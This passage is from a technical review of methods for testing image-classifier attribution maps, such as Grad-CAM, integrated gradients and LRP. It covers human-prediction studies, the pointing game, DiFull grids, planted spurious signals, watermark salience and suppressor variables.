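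This solves the problem only for models trained this way, and it does not help someone who has to explain an existing image classifier. Attention masking in the MRI study avoids artificial pixel values, but under this definition it would count as valid only if training had prepared the transformer for missing patches. A text with all its key words missing may still be unusual for Steerling-8B, because the model learned from words masked at random, while a deletion test masks the most important ones.

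### Whether the maps help people predict the model

A different kind of test measures what people learn from the maps. Colin and colleagues taught participants to predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three sessions, participants first studied images with the classifier's answers and, in some groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because participants could otherwise infer the answer from a map without having learned anything about the model.

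The study recruited 1,150 people online. There were three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background;
- sorting leaves into two kinds that are hard for non-experts to distinguish;
- predicting the answers of an ImageNet classifier on photographs of which it had misclassified half.

Each task had 240 participants after the removal of uncooperative ones, 30 in each of eight groups. One group saw no maps. A control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, which contain no information about the classifier. The other six groups each saw maps from one attribution method. The usefulness of a method is

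utility = accuracy with maps / accuracy without maps

combined over the three sessions. A value above 1 means that the maps helped.

| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
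| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. In the last session, participants who had seen its maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9 per cent for those without maps. Since the control maps did not help, this is good evidence that participants learned something true about the classifier from the Grad-CAM maps. On ImageNet, participants did no better with any method's maps than without maps, and Grad-CAM had the lowest value of all. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, although Grad-CAM has the higher average over the three tasks.

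They also report that none of the faithfulness scores they examined predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a map is, and of how hard it is to tell what the marked region shows, were better at predicting failures. The faithfulness scores may still be accurate, because a useful map has to be understandable as well as correct. A complete list of a network's weights, for example, would be perfectly faithful but too hard to understand to be useful.

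Fel, one of the study's lead authors, draws the same contrast between simple and complex cases in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). Attribution maps were enough to find a bias in simple settings but ineffective in harder ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. Networks may reason too differently from people, or the maps may leave out too much, because they show where a network found its evidence but not what that evidence was. For the wolf classifier, the location was nearly enough, since a highlighted patch of snow needs little interpretation. A highlighted patch on a wolf's muzzle, however, could mean that the network responded to the muzzle's shape, colour or fur texture.

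## Tests on networks whose evidence is known

Unlike removal tests, some tests compare an attribution map with a correct one. People can supply the correct map by marking where the object is, or researchers can build a network so that they know in advance which parts of the input it uses.

### The pointing game

The pointing game checks maps against objects that people have marked in each photograph. A map counts as a hit if its brightest point lies on an object of the class it explains, and the score is the percentage of hits. In 2019, Fong and colleagues ran the game on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and about 50,000 from COCO, a collection with smaller objects. Each table cell gives the score for all photographs, then for the difficult ones.

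| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC | ResNet-50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| DeConvNet | 67.5 / 44.2 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 68.6 / 44.7 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
| Gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 49.6 / 43.9 |
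| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 86.9 / 75.1 | 50.8 / 45.3 | 86.4 / 78.8 | 54.7 / 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 57.3 / 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 / 76.1 | 51.5 / 45.9 | 88.9 / 78.7 | 56.5 / 51.5 |

On PASCAL VOC, DeConvNet does worse than always guessing the centre of the photograph, a rule that uses neither the photograph's content nor the network. The centre is a good guess because the main object often covers it, so the gradient, at 76.3 per cent, beats this rule by less than 7 points. On COCO, the centre is right only 27.8 per cent of the time, and every method beats it.

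Guided backpropagation scores 75.9 per cent even though its maps for different classes are nearly identical. In a photograph with one kind of object, a method doesn't need to distinguish classes. If a photograph contains a dog and a cat that don't overlap, a map that ignores the class can hit only one of them. This weakness is clearer on the difficult photographs. With VGG16 on PASCAL VOC, contrastive excitation backpropagation leads guided backpropagation by 13.5 points on those, compared with 4 points on all photographs.

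The pointing game scores only a map's brightest point, so the rest of the map doesn't count. The result also depends on how researchers prepare the map. Extremal perturbations are on-off masks without a brightest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum. Blurring alone can improve a map's result in removal tests, and it may do the same here.

### Where the object is and what the network used

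A more basic problem is that the annotation shows where the object is in the photograph, not what the network uses to detect it. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects baseball bats, which could get many answers right by looking for a hitter and a glove. If it did, scoring maps against the annotated bat would penalize a map that correctly marked the glove and reward one that wrongly marked the bat.

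A pointing game score therefore depends on both whether the map matches the network and whether the network uses the evidence people expect. The network's high accuracy on test photographs doesn't distinguish the two, because bats and gloves appear together in those photographs too.

### Networks that cannot see part of the picture

One can avoid human annotation by putting several photographs into a grid and explaining the class of one of them. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of two by two photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. The score for a cell is its share of the positive attribution:

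L = (positive attribution inside the cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores ¼. The scoring still assumes that the network uses no evidence for the class from the other cells. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the network's score for one breed may depend on both cells.

Rao and colleagues removed this uncertainty by changing the network. In their test, called DiFull, each photograph in a grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. Pixels outside a cell cannot affect that cell's class score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. This is stricter than painting over the other cells, because the shape and position of a painted patch can still affect the network's output. The top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, so that the test can detect methods that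 mark everything resembling that class.

Grad-CAM attributed part of a class score to cells that had no effect on it. Suppose a channel responds to butterfly wings and has an activation of 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two. The top-left class score has a slope of 1 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying slope by activation at each position gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which places all the attribution in the correct cell and earns a perfect test score. Grad-CAM first averages the slope over the four cells and uses the result, ¼, in each of them. This gives (¼, 0, 0, ¼), which places only half the attribution in the correct cell and earns a test score of ½. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging, did not have this problem.

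The gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect on DiFull. This result was almost guaranteed, because a backward pass cannot send a signal through a connection that does not exist. On the ordinary grid, with all connections in place, their pixel maps put positive attribution outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. DiFull can therefore prove that a map is wrong, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is right. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot check which pixels inside the cell matter.

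Part of Grad-CAM's usual lead on ordinary grids comes from explaining only the last layers of the network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at the same layer.

Blurring the pixel maps also helped. On VGG11, a small relative of VGG-16, heavily blurred integrated gradients maps outscored Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. This may be because the score counts only positive values. If one cell has the values (3, −1) and another (2, −2), the first gets 3/5 of the positive total. Averaging within each cell first gives 1 and 0, so the first cell gets the whole total. On ResNet-18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient times input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which re-centres activations around zero and so makes their signs nearly arbitrary. Adding batch normalization layers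 to VGG11 had the same effect.

An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found similar trends in larger networks. It also found that LRP can outperform every other method, but only when its rules and settings are carefully chosen for the architecture.

### Networks trained to follow a known rule

Kim and colleagues controlled what their networks learned instead of how they were wired. Their pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. They trained networks on seven rules. Two depend on one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present", and five depend on several, such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present". To confirm that a network had learned its rule, they tested it on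 new pictures with every relevant combination of objects.

A map succeeds if more than half of its total attribution lies on the objects the rule uses. For the one-object rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation did not. All methods did worse when the picture also contained an irrelevant object, and only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination of objects for both rules.

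Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached the threshold on average for the more complex rules. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every combination for any of these rules, and it did so only for the rule about both boxes. Integrated gradients maps marked nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from them.

The black background probably favours some methods. If the software stores black as 0, any method that multiplies by the pixel's value gives the background no attribution. The four methods that did badly on the simple rules do not multiply by the pixel's value. The large box covers 100 of 4,096 pixels, so even if each of its pixels gets 20 times as much attribution as a background pixel, the box's share is only

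100 · 20 / (100 · 20 + 3,996) ≈ 0.33

This would count as a failure even though the box would stand out clearly. It may also explain why the gradient and guided backpropagation looked accurate in Yona and Greenfeld's examples, where they judged by eye whether a map marked the right object.

The answer key is also debatable for some of the rules. Under one rule, if the small box is present, the answer is 1 when the large box is there too and 0 otherwise. If the small box is absent, the answer is 0 for an A and 1 for a B. For a picture with an A and the small box, a map should mark the box and avoid the letter, according to the key. But either object alone also gives 0, so which one the network relied on cannot be determined from its accuracy. The rule about both boxes has no such ambiguity when both are present, so its results are easier to interpret.

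### A planted signal that the user does not suspect

Medical images contain accidental clues that a network can exploit. Badgeley and colleagues, for example, found that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether attribution maps would alert users to such clues if they did not already suspect them.

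The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed the network as reliant if it moved more than 85 per cent of those images to the class that had carried the signal in training, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

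They then used SSIM to measure how similar the maps were. In the table, the ideal map marks only the tag, and the values are for the hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
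| Reliant against normal network, image with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant against normal network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row suggests that maps reveal the tag if the user looks at an image that contains it. But the values in the second row are not much lower, so a user might also conclude that a normal network relies on the tag. For dog breeds, the gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the reliant one (0.71). The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

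The SSIM values in the first two rows are inflated because the ideal map is blank outside the tag, so even an entirely blank map would match it almost everywhere. The difference between the rows is therefore more informative than either value alone.

The last row represents a user who sees only ordinary images. A high value means that the reliant network's maps look normal, as they clearly do for guided backpropagation. The gradient's low value may be partly due to noise, and comparing two normal networks would show whether it is. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. To confirm a suspected signal, they advise using an image that contains it and computing the map for the class it favours.

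They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned some participants beforehand about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating of a network that relied on a spurious signal was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. With the warning, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3. The median fell to 2 only when participants had the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names.

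*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals. It also proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation.

### Brightness and contrast

In a well-known success for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. The map marked a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly in pictures of one class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map would have marked the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

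They used 4,800 pictures of cats and as many of dogs, and trained networks on three versions. In one, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a bright translucent watermark. In another, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class. The last had no watermarks. They then measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area, relative to the average for the whole picture, and compared five possible explanations:

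- **Informativeness.** Scores are high if the watermark predicted the class during training.
- **Suppression.** Scores are also high if the network needs the watermark only to remove its effect from other pixels.
- **Novelty.** Scores are high if the network never saw a watermark in training.
- **Salience.** Scores are high whenever a bright or sharp-edged watermark is in the picture, whatever the network learned.
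- **None of these,** or several together.

The networks trained on the 80/20 version did use the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92 per cent on similar data to 79 per cent when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Yet for all three groups of networks, the watermark's area got about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was not. The table shows what percentage of the variation in these scores each factor explains.

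| Method | Watermark present or absent | Trained with 80/20 or 50/50 | Trained with 50/50 or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeConvNet | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 13 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 10 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 17 |

Gradient SHAP is related to integrated gradients but averages over several baselines. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator in LRP, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions separately. A plain edge detector gave a similar pattern, with the watermark explaining 39 per cent of the variation.

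To separate brightness from contrast, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with an inverted encoding, in which 1 stands for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures look the same and the networks were just as accurate. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution than they did without the watermark. Integrated gradients gave the same result, except in networks trained without watermarks, where the attribution did not visibly change. These three methods therefore depend on the size of the numbers that encode the pixels, as Kindermans and colleagues had shown for shifted inputs. The watermark still raised the attribution from DeConvNet and LRP-αβ, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges.

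A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In one version of the training data, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. In another, the changes were unrelated to the class. Brighter test pictures got more attribution on the lightness values with every method except DeConvNet, both for networks trained on either version and for those trained on unchanged pictures.

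These results undermine the watermark story as evidence that LRP reveals what a network has learned. They do not show that training has no effect, and Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty may also contribute. The 2 to 3 per cent figure may understate the effect of training if the calculation includes pictures without a watermark, where there is little difference to explain. However, the scores for watermarked pictures alone also looked similar for the 80/20 and 50/50 networks, except with LRP-αβ.

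The study used absolute values, which hide whether a watermark counted for or against a class. It also left out the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and occlusion. Most importantly, it did not measure how much the watermark changed each network's output. Networks trained without watermarks ranked dogs and cats slightly less accurately when half the test pictures had one, so the watermark did affect them. A map that highlights the watermark could therefore be faithful to such a network, even though the watermark does not indicate the class.

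### Inputs that only cancel noise

Whether such a map would be right is the question behind the dispute about suppressor variables. A suppressor carries no information about the label by itself, but helps the model remove noise from another input. Let the label y and the noise n each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let

x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n

The model f = x₁ − x₂ is always right. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the map (x₁, −x₂) when the baseline is zero.

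| y | n | Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) |
| 1 | −1 | (0, −1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | −1 | (−2, 1) |

Someone who sees only x₂ has to guess y and is right half the time. Someone who sees only x₁ knows y when x₁ is 2 or −2 and has to guess when x₁ is 0, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who sees both inputs is always right.

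Clark and colleagues argue that a map should leave out x₂. They follow Wilming and colleagues, who hold that an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Users who search for shortcuts, causes of a disease or ways to change a decision are likely to read a marked input as a predictor. They may then try to fix a model that was working well. For example, a model that predicts reoffending might use race only to remove the influence of race from its prediction. If a map marks race, the user cannot tell from the map whether the model is doing this or discriminating.

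The case for marking x₂ is that the model uses it. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output by 1 in every row and lowers the accuracy to 75 per cent. In the second row, x₁ is already zero, so a map without x₂ would be blank although the output is 1. Omitting x₂ would also violate the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, because the input in that row differs from the baseline only in x₂.

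Another drawback of using association with the label as a criterion is that it depends only on the data. The model g = x₁ ignores x₂, but x₁ and x₂ have the same associations with y as before, so a map based on those associations alone could not distinguish g from f. Moreover, x₂ is uninformative only by itself, since it determines the label when x₁ is 0.

Marking x₂ is therefore correct for a map meant to be faithful to the model. But the critics are right that the map cannot show why the model uses x₂. Clark and colleagues mention that one can find out by combining the model with a separate statistical test of each input. If the model uses an input that has no association with the label, that input is a suppressor. Such testing is easier for a table of patient data than for photographs, where the same pixel can show an ear in one picture and grass in the next.

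### From built networks to natural ones

An attribution method that works on a network built to depend on a box or a tag may not work on one trained on ordinary data, because that network may combine hundreds of weak clues. The planted clue is also usually conspicuous. Clark and colleagues point out that a method that simply favours bright or sharp-edged regions will do well if the clue is bright and sharp-edged. They recommend planting features that blend into the picture.

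Kim and colleagues reply that their test gives a rough upper limit on performance, because real pictures are harder. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell well below the threshold, even for the one-object rules. This supports the claim that success on a black background is not enough. It does not show that a method failing the test will fail everywhere, particularly if the failure comes from faint attribution spread over a large background.

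Rao and colleagues reduced the gap by keeping the convolutional layers of a network trained on ordinary photographs and changing only how they connect to the class scores. They also tested a less artificial version, in which neighbouring cells can still influence each other near their shared border, and the results were very similar. Grad-CAM's mistake with the repeated class is likely to occur in ordinary networks too, because the averaging that causes it is part of the method, but it can't occur in networks where the slopes are the same at every position, such as an unmodified ResNet-50.

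Adebayo and colleagues also come close to practical use, with real X-rays and a visible tag like the clues that hospitals add by accident. Their negative result is more informative than a success would have been, since such a tag should be among the easier signals to find. Still, a method that fails one built test may pass another. Guided backpropagation failed on Kim's simplest rules but marked the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. A good result is most likely to carry over when the user's network, images and question resemble those in the test.
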